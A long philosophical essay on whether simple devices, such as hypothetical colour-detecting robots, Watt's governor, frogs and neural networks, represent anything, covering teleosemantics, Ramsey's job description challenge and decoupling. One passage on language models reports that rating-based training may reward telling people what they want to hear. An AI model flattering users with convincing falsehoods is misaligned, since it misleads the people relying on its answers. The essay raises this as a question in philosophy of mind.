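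Pylyshyn argued that vision needs such pointers because it takes in a scene bit by bit. Suppose you notice that something is red and then that it is also round. You could record the second fact by recalling the description "the red thing" and adding that the round thing is identical to it. In *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision*, he thought this far too cumbersome, because the visual system would have to retrieve an old description for every new fact. If the object already has an index *a*, the visual system only has to add Round(*a*).

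The best-known evidence comes from Pylyshyn and Storm's *Tracking multiple independent targets* (1988). Seven students saw ten identical white crosses, one to five of which flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. During this time a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. Because the crosses looked the same, the students could identify the targets only by tracking them as they moved. With five targets, they still responded correctly to 85.6 per cent of the squares that replaced a target.

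The students might have done this by moving their attention quickly from one target to the next, storing each position and coming back to it later. Pylyshyn and Storm ran a second experiment with speeds and distances at which they calculated this strategy would be right no more than about 40 per cent of the time. People were right 87 per cent of the time. But if attention can switch between targets faster than they assumed, the strategy would do better than 40 per cent.

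A later result of Pylyshyn's own is harder to fit with the idea that tracking preserves identity. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), people followed the targets successfully but were poor at recalling which target was which. They could tell that a cross was one of the targets, but not whether it was the one that had started in, say, the top corner. In that respect they were rather like Pengi, since they knew the cross's role but not which individual it was.

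Pylyshyn could reply that an index may stay on the same object even if the person can't report which object it is. But researchers still disagree about whether indexes are needed. Ayare and Srivastava (2024) argued for an account of tracking that doesn't use them in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*.

### The blue thing ahead

A description in Agre's style, the-blue-thing-ahead-that-I-am-firing-at, would capture the signal's relation to Robot A and its role in the robot's activity, but Robot A doesn't have the machinery to pick out a *thing*. One large blue ball, two smaller ones side by side, or part of a blue wall could all produce the same average colour value. Agre and Chapman, by contrast, designed Pengi's visual system to treat a patch as an object if it has boundaries and moves as a whole.

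Robot B's memory doesn't help much, because it stores only a direction. Suppose the robot is still turning left after a ball that has rolled behind the cupboard. If somebody swaps the hidden ball for another one, nothing in the robot changes, and nothing it has stored becomes false. If the original ball rolls out on the right, the robot responds to blue on the right without connecting it to the ball it lost. A marker would have tracked the ball itself for as long as it was in view.

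A critic of deictic representation could go further and argue that a system which never distinguishes one object from another responds only to features, such as blueness on the left. Such a system is like a person who can report that it is raining here but can't pick out a particular cloud. This seems right about Robots A and B. It is less convincing about Pengi, because following one ice cube among many is a way of distinguishing it from the others, even if Pengi keeps no record of the cube once the marker moves on.

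In *Writing and Representation*, a working paper dated a month before he submitted his thesis, Agre (1988) doubted on philosophical grounds whether his entities and aspects should count as representations at all. In *Representation and indexicality*, Agre (1997) later proposed that the most basic forms of representation are facets of an agent's continuing interaction with its surroundings. On that view, it would be a mistake to ask what Pengi's wires, taken on their own, are about.

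Even if the critic is right about Robot A, the robot's signal could still be about something. A report that it is raining here doesn't pick out any object, but it is still false on a dry day. Robot A's signal might likewise be wrong about blue without being about any particular blue thing.

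## Content from function: the teleosemantic case for minimal representation

If Robot A's signal can be wrong about blue, there must be a standard it can fail to meet, and correlation doesn't supply one. Biologists use such a standard when they say an organ is failing. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, so stopping counts as a failure. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the function of the state or of the mechanisms that make or use it. These theories give very simple devices their best chance of having representations, since a part can have a function without having symbolic labels or understanding anything.

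### Functions with a history

Most teleosemantic theories explain a thing's function by its history. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Hearts make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function, because it isn't why animals have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories describes a counterexample that Wright accepted. A man grips a pole, and the electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip is still there because it lets the current through, so Wright's formula absurdly implies that letting the current through is the grip's function.

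Later definitions of function refer to natural selection. In 1991, Karen Neander defined an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers evolved from wings but flight is no longer their function.

A part can have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan's (1995) example in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* is the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Evolution has kept the reflex because of the few times it works.

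Robot A, as Alexander described it, has no such history. Suppose an engineer breeds robots. She puts a batch with randomly varied rules into rooms containing blue and yellow boxes. She keeps the robots that destroy the most blue boxes, copies them with small random changes, and scraps the rest. After hundreds of batches, she has a robot with exactly Robot A's rule. During the breeding, no room contained a hologram and no camera had a colour-inverting lens.

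### Indicating blue

Dretske's strict notion of indication, which requires certainty, left no room for error. He later allowed for error by appealing to functions. In one of his examples, a doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door as long as only visitors ring the bells in that neighbourhood. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. But the bell's function is still to indicate visitors, so a ring caused by a squirrel counts as an error.

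Roughly, Dretske holds that a state R represents a condition C if and only if selection or learning recruited R for indicating C and for causing a certain movement. The bred robot's signal seems to qualify. In the breeding rooms it came on only when a blue box was in view, and the engineer copied the robots in which it also fired the laser. So when the signal comes on for the hologram, it wrongly represents a blue box as being in view.

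Dretske noticed, however, that a second description fits this kind of history equally well. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The signal from the tiny magnets is then wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but correct if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because the bacteria used the field to find the sediment. The bred robot used blue light to find boxes, so its signal may likewise be correct about the hologram, even though the shot was wasted.

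Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If a creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, there is no fixed list of nearer signals that its state might represent instead. A robot that learned to find blue boxes with its camera, then by the smell of their paint, then by whatever else worked, would have a state about the boxes. Robot A has one way of detecting blue and learns no others, so on this version its signal has no definite content. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually fixed. The requirement also seemed to exclude innate perception. In 1988 Dretske dropped learning as a condition for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour. This left him without an account of how innate states come to be about distant things.

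Jerry Fodor also objected that if indication requires certainty, there can't be any false alarms while selection or learning is recruiting the state. He doubted that real creatures often meet this condition, and a breeder would certainly tolerate a few wasted shots.

The lens is a clearer case of error on Dretske's account. With the lens on, the signal no longer correlates with blue boxes or with blue light from the room. If its function was to indicate either, the signal misrepresents.

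### Reports that are also commands

Ruth Millikan started from the mechanism that uses a state, which she called its *consumer*. In Robot A, this is the routine that fires the laser. On her account, a description's truth condition is whatever has to be the case for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. Her example is the belief that an umbrella is in the hall closet. The umbrella has to be there for the belief to help its owner stay dry in the way that beliefs normally help.

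The bred robot has its firing routine because the routine destroyed blue boxes, and the routine can do that only when a blue box is in front of the laser. So the signal means that a blue box is there, and it is false both in the hologram room and under the lens. In both cases the camera, the threshold test and the laser work as they always did, and only the conditions have changed. Millikan allowed for such cases in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, noting that a device may have to work in abnormal conditions and so produce something that can't do its job.

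Her theory also covers states that have never occurred before. A chameleon's skin may form a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is the function of the mechanism that produced it. Similarly, Robot C's running total may reach a value that no robot has stored before. If breeding had given the totalling mechanism the function of getting the robot home, the new total would have that function too.

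Millikan's best-known proposal about simple representations is that the most primitive ones are directive and descriptive at once. She named these *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in *The Story of Doctor Dolittle*. She explained the two terms with a grocery list, an example she took from Elizabeth Anscombe. The list is directive when you use it to decide what to buy and descriptive when you use it to record what you have bought. If the list and the groceries don't match, you bought the wrong things in the first case, whereas in the second the list is wrong.

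A hen's food call is both directive and descriptive. It is directive because its function is to bring her chicks to the food, and descriptive because it can nourish them only if there is food. We could translate it as "here's food now" or as "come here now and eat!" Millikan assumed, reasonably, that the chicks don't form a belief that there is food, recall a desire to eat and then infer what to do. The call directly prompts them to run to wherever the hen has found food.

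Robot A's if-then rule works in much the same way. The program doesn't record that something blue is ahead, store a goal of destroying blue things, or combine the two. STRIPS does all three, because it can use a fact only by reasoning about how that fact bears on a goal. Millikan argued that purely descriptive and purely directive states are useless to a creature that can't draw such practical inferences. Robot A can't draw any, so if its signal represents anything, it has to serve as both report and command. In the hologram room the report is false, and the robot carries out the command to fire but destroys nothing.

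Robot C's total is less obviously a pushmi-pullyu representation, because the robot keeps it for a long time before acting on it. Millikan considered a similar case in honeybees, which may mark the position of nectar on an inner map. She thought that if a bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation. By the same reasoning, Robot C's total would be one too, since the robot uses it only to drive home.

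This proposal may not combine well with the rest of Millikan's theory. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argued that together they make every representation a pushmi-pullyu one. If so, the label applies to a planner's formulas as well as Robot A's signal, so it can't distinguish the primitive cases. Defenders have answered that the reasons for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations don't depend on any particular theory of content. That answer seems right for Robot A, since its program shows that it has no separate facts and goals.

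### Causes and explanations

Neander returned to the mechanism that produces a state. She held that a simple sensory state represents C if that mechanism has the function of producing it in response to C. Her main example was the toad. The biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert had moved strips of cardboard past hungry toads. The toads turned towards a strip and snapped when it moved lengthwise, like a worm, but mostly ignored the same strip when it stood on end. Neander concluded that certain cells in the toad's brain represent something of a particular size, shape and motion, because the visual system has the function of activating them in response to such things.

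On Neander's account, the bred robot's signal means "something blue". With the lens on, the signal is wrong because yellow things set it off. The hologram raises Dretske's problem again, since both the light and the box caused the signal in the breeding rooms. Neander's solution was that an animal responds to light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round. The same was true of the bred robot, so its response to the hologram is an error. But this solution depends on what the responses were for as well as what caused them, so Neander's account is closer to Millikan's than it first appears.

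Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, based content on both a system's functions and the relations between its internal states and the world. The functions must be *task functions*, which are outcomes that the system produces robustly, from a range of starting points, and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by helping the organism to survive. The system produces these outcomes by exploiting a relation between its internal states and the world. This relation may be a correlation or a match in structure, like the one between a street map and a town, and one of Shea's examples is the map of places in a rat's hippocampus. A state gets its content from the relation that directly explains how the system succeeds at its task.

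The bred robot succeeds because its signal correlates with the presence of a blue box where the laser points, so the signal is wrong about the hologram and wrong under the lens. Robot A's success may not be robust enough to qualify. It can hit a box from anywhere in the room, but it always responds to the same single feature. A bred version of Robot C would have a stronger claim, because it could get home from many places by many routes, and the match between its total and its real position would explain how.

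Suppose the lens stays on and the engineer now copies the robots that destroy the most yellow boxes. After enough batches, the signal would mean yellow on all four accounts, and what used to be an error would be a correct response. None of the accounts specifies exactly when the meaning changes, just as biologists can't say exactly when flippers stopped being for flight.

### Designers, breeders and lightning

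Alexander's original robot got its rule from a programmer who presumably wanted it to find blue things. This gives the rule a function in the everyday sense, just as a trackpad has the function of moving the cursor. But teleosemantics aims to explain underived meaning, so it can't rely on functions that come from somebody's intentions. If the signal counts as false only because of the programmer's purpose, its content derives from the programmer's mind, as the content of the planner's label B did, and John Searle and others have denied that derived content is genuine.

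A hand-written rule can acquire a selection history later. If a company keeps the rule in next year's model because this year's robots destroyed blue things, the new robots have the rule because of what it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that AI systems arguably undergo selection at least as much as other artefacts do, because building them involves so many design choices. But those choices are intentional, and a strict teleosemanticist requires a non-intentional selection process.

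The same complaint applies to the bred robot, since the engineer decided which robots to copy. But she intended only the result. She never chose a blue threshold and may not know the robot has one. A farmer who breeds from his best sheepdogs decides what the dogs will be good at without deciding what the cells in their eyes respond to. If his choices don't prevent those cells from having functions, it is hard to see why the engineer's should prevent the robot's signal from having one.

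A robot could also learn the rule by trial and error. It might start with random settings for how much each colour counts, score a point whenever it destroyed a blue box, and keep the changes that raised its score. Dretske, David Papineau and Shea all accept learning as a source of functions. Once its settings stop changing, the trained robot could match the hand-coded one part for part and behave the same way in every room. Both would fire at the hologram, but the trained robot's signal would be false in its own right, while the hand-coded robot's would be false only relative to the programmer's purpose.

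Many philosophers find such a result hard to accept, and Donald Davidson's "Swampman" (1987) is the standard example. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being, which talks and acts like a person. Classical teleosemantics implies that none of the duplicate's inner states are about anything, because it has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. Lightning in a scrapyard could also produce a third Robot A, with the same parts as the other two but no programmer, breeder or training.

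According to Landau and Keren (2026) in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. Once Swampman interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback, some of its patterns of behaviour become stable because they succeed, and its states start to represent. This makes the initial lack of content much easier to accept, since a human duplicate would be learning within minutes. The same reply doesn't apply to the scrapyard robot, which has a fixed rule and can't learn. Shea also allows content to come from outcomes that help an organism survive, but the robot isn't an organism, and destroying blue boxes doesn't keep it going.

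Some teleosemanticists would say that Swampman has no thoughts. They see themselves as discovering what representation is, as chemists discovered what water is, and they don't expect the answer to fit every intuition. A forged banknote may work in a vending machine, but its origin still makes it a forgery. The comparison is only partly convincing. An engineer repairing the three robots would draw the same diagram for each and predict the same shots, so the difference in content would not help explain anything they did next.

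Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, found the replies to Swampman unsatisfactory and concluded that representation should not depend on natural selection. He preferred a notion of function that doesn't refer to the past. The most popular such notion comes from Robert Cummins, who identified a part's function with its contribution to some activity of the whole system. Cummins's notion gives all three robots the same functions, but it makes failure harder to explain. If we analyse Robot A as a machine that destroys blue things, the lens stops the signal from making its usual contribution. If we analyse it as a machine that fires whenever a number passes a threshold, the signal still makes its contribution. Without a history, we have no reason to prefer the first analysis.

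### What the frog sees

Even with a suitable history, it may be unclear which content a state has. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes indeterminate function as the main objection to these theories. The usual example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The brain state that triggers the snap might mean *fly*, *food*, *small dark moving thing* or *small moving shadow on the retina*. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these nearly always occurred together, so natural selection favoured responding to all of them together.

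The problem extends beyond frogs. Baker and colleagues point out that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture.

On Millikan's account, the frog's state represents food. The mechanisms that use the state include the tongue and the stomach, and they have helped frogs survive only when the thing caught was nutritious, which its being small and dark did not ensure. Millikan (2001), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, argued more generally that even the most primitive representations are mostly about things at a distance. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, as most people would say. The weakness is that nothing in the frog's visual system distinguishes food from pellets. A biologist explaining why the frog snapped has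 to mention size, darkness and movement, but not food.

Neander argues that the state means something small, dark and moving, because the visual system has the function of responding to such things. This agrees well with how biologists describe the cells. But it implies that a frog that swallows pellets represents them correctly every time, even though they are not food. For a clear case of error, Neander could point to toads with injuries to one part of the brain, which snap at almost anything that moves, including large objects that a healthy toad would avoid.

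Shea would look for the correlation that best explains how the frog feeds itself. A correlation with catchable food explains this more directly than a correlation with shadows, because a shadow on the retina contributes only through the thing that casts it. But he doesn't expect the contents of simple systems to be perfectly precise. This is sensible, since a frog has no use for the difference between *fly* and *small edible insect*, but a theory that allows too much imprecision makes it unclear when the frog is wrong.

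The bred robot's signal has the same range of possible contents if the engineer wanted to get rid of poisonous boxes, and those boxes were always blue. The table shows when the signal would be true under each of four possible contents.

| If the signal means… | Hologram of a blue box | Harmless blue toy | Yellow toy seen through the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue light on the camera's sensor | true | true | true |
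| blue light coming from the room | true | true | false |
| a blue object | false | true | false |
| a poisonous box | false | false | false |

Millikan's account favours the poisonous box as the content, and Neander's favours the blue object. The hologram is an error on both accounts, but they differ on the toy. The first content, light on a sensor inside the camera, is the hardest to defend, because the laser has to hit something in the room and the light explains a hit only through what is there. If we set that content aside, the yellow toy is an error on every remaining reading, so the lens is better evidence than the hologram that Robot A's signal can misrepresent.

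We can be sure of this even though we can't choose between the last three rows. Indeterminacy shows that the signal's content is vague, and a vague report can still be plainly false. Someone who says there are "a lot" of people in an empty room is wrong, however many people "a lot" means.

### Does training give a network the right functions?

Trained systems like the robot are now common. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or *weights*, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, comparing its scores with those of human credit assessors. With different training data, the same initial network could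 have ended up judging people's political affiliation. So the number is plausibly about credit partly because of how the network was trained.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, satisfies the teleosemantic demand for a selection process. One doubt is that training usually involves no population and no copying. Instead, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a single network's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce them. But the lack of copying doesn't seem decisive, because Justin Garson has proposed that keeping some things and not others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces, and several teleosemanticists accept learning as a source of functions anyway.

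It is harder to say which functions training gives a model. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function, and they accept that it concerns only language. They think the model can gain a further, "ultimate" function at a later stage, when people rank its answers, partly for truthfulness, and training shifts it towards the higher-ranked answers. Because the truth of an answer depends on the facts, they conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and misrepresents when it produces a false one. They also suggest that a few examples in a prompt, such as colour words paired with numerical colour codes, can give a model a temporary function that depends on how the world is.

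Raters reward answers they take to be true, so a convincing falsehood earns the same reward as a truth. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves list as an initial reason for doubt that this stage trains models to tell people what they want to hear. The function might therefore be to produce true answers or to produce answers that raters approve of, which is the same ambiguity as in the frog's case. Lucie's score could likewise be about her creditworthiness or about what an assessor would have said. A teleosemanticist can argue that truth explains much of the approval, just as food explains why snapping at dark specks was useful to frogs. That argument depends on how well raters can recognize the truth, and it is weakest on subjects where they can't check the answer.

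Landau and Keren use teleosemantics to criticise a claim about what large networks represent. According to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), different networks become more alike internally as they improve because they all approximate one underlying reality. The evidence is that different networks increasingly treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that these measurements are correlations, and so can't establish what an internal state is about or when it is mistaken. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger networks are more likely to resemble each other by chance, and that much of the reported similarity disappeared once they corrected for this. Following Shea, Landau and Keren still think that learning could give a network's states content, and they want researchers to find out which states a network uses for which tasks.

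Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is more sceptical. Wu argues that teleosemantics, like its main rivals, can't explain how a system first comes to have representations, because at some step it relies on concepts that apply only to systems that already represent things. One of Wu's examples is Dretske's learning period, during which a state is supposed to become a representation by acquiring the function of indicating something. Wu thinks the system needs a suitable causal and functional organisation before the state can acquire that function.

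This objection doesn't seem to work against Millikan's account of the bred robot. The firing routine didn't need to use representations when the breeding began. It only had to be connected, by chance at first, to a signal that often came on when a blue box was ahead. The rest came from copying some robots and scrapping others. The robot did need some structure at the start, but a wire from a camera to a laser isn't yet a representation.

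Wu's definition of representation is a bigger obstacle for Robot A. For the states Wu means, an error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, and it isn't enough for an outside observer to judge that something has gone wrong. When the laser passes through the hologram, nothing in the robot registers a miss. In the breeding rooms, misses mattered only because the engineer, who was outside the robots, decided which to scrap. A network's errors change its weights during training, but usually the training program computes the corrections, and once training ends a false answer changes nothing.

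The bacteria that follow a magnet to their deaths don't register a mistake either, so Wu's condition also excludes many biological cases. Wu allows that states which fail the condition may count as representations in some weaker sense, and a teleosemanticist could make only that weaker claim about Robot A's signal. William Ramsey and Tyler Burge would reject even that claim, since they think a device can have the function of detecting something without representing it.

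## The case that detecting and steering are not representing

Ramsey and Burge can accept that Robot A's signal makes the laser fire, and even that breeding gave the signal that function. They deny that this is enough for the signal to represent blue. Philosophers had earlier had much the same argument about a part of a steam engine.

### Watt's governor

A factory steam engine speeds up when somebody disconnects one of the machines it drives. James Watt controlled the speed with a device that windmills already used. He geared a vertical spindle to the engine's flywheel and hinged two arms to the spindle, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine runs too fast, the spindle spins faster and the balls swing out and up. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

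In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Timothy van Gelder compared this governor with an imaginary computerised one. The computer would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. To do this, it would need an internal number for the speed. Van Gelder thought that Watt's governor contained nothing like that number, and that minds might work more like the governor than like the computer.

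He described the arms with an equation for their angle θ from the vertical:

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spin, where ω is the engine's speed and *n* depends on the gearing. The second is the pull of gravity on arms of length *l*, and the third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging up and down for ever.

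If the engine's speed stays constant, the arms settle at the angle θ where spin and gravity balance, given by cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees when they turn once a second, and at about 70 degrees when they turn 1.2 times a second. At any speed below about 0.7 turns a second, they hang straight down.

In a working engine the speed doesn't stay constant, because the angle of the arms sets the valve and the valve affects the speed. Van Gelder gave a second equation, in outline only, in which the change in ω depends on the valve. So the angle and the speed are always changing each other.

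Van Gelder argued that it is misleading to say the angle represents the engine's speed, partly because engineers explain the governor without talking about representations. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that it doesn't matter whether they use the word. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to put the speed into a form that could. An engineer who explains this has described the angle as standing in for the speed.

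Van Gelder also denied that angle and speed correlate properly. If a worker disconnects a loom, the engine speeds up at once but the arms take a moment to rise. During that moment the angle controls the valve even though it still fits the old speed. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong. Borrowing a point from Millikan, he argued that the alarms of an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if there had never been a leak and every alarm had been false.

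Van Gelder's main objection was that angle and speed are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior", and that standing for something is too simple a relation to capture this. Bechtel saw no conflict between mutual influence and representation, and he seems to be right. Two people haggling over a carpet each estimate what the other will accept. Each estimate affects the offers, and so changes what the other will accept, but it is still an estimate.

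Van Gelder and Bechtel began from nearly the same definition. Van Gelder, following John Haugeland, took a representation to be a state that stands in for something else under some general representational scheme, and so lets the system respond appropriately to that thing. He also expected the notion to help explain how the system works. Bechtel emphasized that a representation has a user. In the governor, the angle carries information about the flywheel, and the valve mechanism uses that information. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, thought the disagreement most likely came from different conceptions of representation. Bechtel's conception is broad, since almost any control device with a sensor would satisfy it.

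Baltieri and colleagues (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed how easily one can describe the governor in representational terms. They derived equations on which it has a model of the steam engine and acts to reduce its prediction errors. They recommended the mathematics as a modelling tool, but took the result as a reason for caution because such a model may exist only in an observer's description. So the fact that we can describe a device as representing something is very weak evidence that it does.

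### Relays and firing pins

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) turned the demand for explanation into a general test, which he called the *job description challenge*. He wanted to know what a state has to do inside a system to count as a representation at all, whereas most philosophers had been trying to explain how a representation gets its particular content.

Tonneau quotes one of Ramsey's comparisons. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in the body is a pump, but when we ask how it works, she can only tell us that it absorbs a chemical. Her claim is false, because a pump has to move material from one place to another and she has described a sponge. Ramsey thought that many scientists make the same mistake when they say that a cell "represents" whatever reliably triggers it.

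Ramsey's best-known counterexample is the firing pin in a gun. When somebody pulls the trigger, the pin reliably moves and the gun fires, and gunmakers put the pin there for that purpose. It therefore has the correlation and the function that Dretske required, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. Ramsey also imagined planting a tree in his backyard for shade. The length of its shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he chose the spot because of that, but he uses the shadow only to keep cool.

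As Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed*, Ramsey thought scientists relied on the same faulty notion when they ascribed representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the traps of Venus flytraps. He considered all of these *receptors*, or states that something in the environment reliably causes. A receptor that triggers a response is a relay. Ramsey compared scientists who still call such states representations to Copernicus, who kept the solid spheres that were supposed to hold up the stars even after his own theory had removed the main reason for them.

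Robot A fits this description well. When the blue value passes the threshold, the signal comes on and the laser fires. Adding that the signal represents blue doesn't help us predict any shot we couldn't already predict.

A defender could reply that the firing pin is a poor comparison. Eric Thomson, who had studied how leeches locate a touch, said in the online discussion *Who's Afraid of Representation?* that neuroscientists don't normally count a state as representing something unless it both varies with that thing and guides behaviour towards it. The firing pin doesn't make the gun do anything to the trigger, whereas Robot A's signal makes the robot shoot at the blue patch, and a flytrap closes on the fly.

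This separates Robot A from the gun, but not from every relay. A mousetrap's catch responds to the mouse's weight and brings the bar down on the mouse. Most people would be as reluctant to say that the catch represents a mouse as to say that the pin represents a trigger. People can agree that calling these parts representations is absurd and still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Akagi, for example, found Ramsey's argument compelling but rejected a different premise.

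Some roboticists would ban the word "representation" from descriptions of mechanisms. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey pointed out that a clock can be fully specified by its weights, cogs and springs, without mentioning timekeeping. He thought "representation" was a mental term that applied, if at all, to a whole creature behaving in its surroundings. He compared using it for a part to explaining that lettuce makes rabbits sleepy because it is soporific, which only means that it causes sleep.

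Harvey is right that renaming a part doesn't explain how it works. But engineers routinely describe parts by what they are for. "Valve" isn't a purely physical term either, since valves come in many shapes and materials and are valves because of what they do. If "representation" is a term like "valve", a part of a machine could be one without having a mind, and whether it is one would depend on exactly what a representation has to do.

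Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more basic objection. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argued that no amount of covariation yields content. They called the gap between covariation and truth the "hard problem of content" and concluded that simple minds respond to the world without representing it. Teleosemanticists agree that covariation isn't enough, but say that function supplies the missing standard. Hutto and Myin reply that function gives only a standard of working properly, as it does for a heart, and that this is not yet truth. The best teleosemantic answer is to point to cases like Robot A with the lens on, where, unlike in a failing heart, nothing has broken but the signal no longer matches the world. The two sides disagree about whether such a mismatch counts as falsehood, and no experiment on the robot would settle that.

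### Seeing the same colour in a different light

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge (2010) thought that the most primitive kind of representation is perceptual, and that its mark is *perceptual constancy*, the capacity to track a property of a distant thing while the stimulation from it changes. A white shirt looks white both indoors and in sunlight, although far more light reaches the eye in sunlight. A person walking away doesn't seem to shrink, although the image on the retina does. In his view, a system without this capacity only registers what is happening at its sensory surfaces and doesn't represent anything. He thought that some insects and spiders have perceptual constancies.

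Robot A doesn't meet this condition. Suppose its threshold is 50, a blue box reflects two-thirds of the blue light that falls on it, and a grey wall reflects one-third. With 100 units of blue light in the room, the box gives a value of 67 and the wall 33, so the robot fires at the box. If somebody dims the lamps to 60 units, the box gives only 40 and the robot ignores it. If somebody turns them up to 200, the wall gives 67 and the robot fires at the wall. The signal depends on how much blue light enters the camera, which depends only partly on the colour of the box.

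An engineer could improve the robot with one extra line of code. The box's blue value is twice the wall's in all three lightings, so a robot that fired only at patches with at least one and a half times the blue value of their surroundings would hit the box each time and not the wall. This is a crude form of colour constancy, and the robot would still make mistakes if a coloured spotlight lit one part of the wall.

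Burge did not count every correction for changing stimulation as a constancy, so he might reject this one. But then he would have to say how much more a system needs, and it would be surprising if a single division made the difference between registering light and representing a colour. His test is more convincing as an answer to the frog problem. A system whose state stays the same when the light changes but the colour doesn't is responding to the colour, which is a reason to choose *a blue object* over *blue light* as the content.

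Robot C is hard to assess. Its total is the same whether it drives three metres east and then four metres north or the reverse, so a single state corresponds to one place after very different sequences of wheel movements. That looks rather like constancy, but the station isn't stimulating the robot's sensors, so the robot can hardly be perceiving it.

### When the thing has gone

Haugeland's own account of representation, in *Representational Genera* (1991), has a condition that van Gelder and Bechtel didn't discuss. A system needs something to stand in for a feature of the world only if that feature isn't always present to it, since otherwise the system can just respond to the feature. This condition would have helped van Gelder, because the governor's arms never have to stand in for an absent flywheel. If the drive to the spindle broke, the arms would drop, the valve would open and the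 engine would race.

The governor lacks what is usually called *decoupling*, where a state continues to guide behaviour towards something that isn't affecting the sensors at the time. This fits one of the main reasons psychologists have had for believing in representations, which Kenneth Aizawa described in *Who's Afraid of Representation?* as the need to explain why people and animals don't merely react to present stimuli. People remember names and dates, and many animals remember where they have hidden food. Aizawa gave Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert as a good example of a device driven by stimuli.

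Wheeler (1994), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls?*, discussed a borderline case, a robot built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues. One of its layers constantly maps nearby obstacles, giving their direction and distance relative to the robot's heading. The robot doesn't store the map or consult it later. Wheeler was willing to call the map a representation of sorts, but he thought that if robots like this were the right model, the notion of representation would have to change fundamentally. The map fails the decoupling test because it is only ever about what the robot is currently sensing.

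Robot A fails for the same reason. Robot B passes for the ten seconds that its switch stays on. Robot C passes more impressively because it can drive back to a station that has been out of range for an hour.

Robot B's success suggests that decoupling is too weak a condition for representation, since a delay is enough to produce it. Plants can be decoupled in this sense too. Harvey describes a flower, *Malvastrum rotundifolium*, that follows the sun during the day and turns overnight to face where the sun will rise. If that direction changes, some plants adjust within a couple of days. At midnight the flower is facing something that isn't affecting it. One can either accept that the plant represents the dawn or look for a stricter condition.

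When a person reaches quickly for a cup, signals from the arm arrive too late to guide the movement. In *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999), Andy Clark and Rick Grush suggested that the brain uses an *emulator*, a circuit that receives a copy of the command to the muscles and predicts the signals the arm will send back. The brain can use this prediction in place of the real signals during the reach. The emulator can also run while the arm stays still, which may be what happens when somebody imagines reaching.

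None of the three robots can do this. Robot C's total changes only when its wheels turn, so it would have to drive two metres north to work out where that would take it.

Ward (2026) applied a different kind of decoupling to states that work like commands. On Ward's account, such a state represents an outcome only if it can help bring that outcome about through different sorts of behaviour. Robot A's signal can produce only a shot, so calling it the cause of the shot explains everything it does, and we gain nothing by adding that it represents the destruction of something blue. A state that made the robot shoot a blue box, push it off a ledge or cover it up, depending on the situation, would be different, because those actions would have only their outcome in common.

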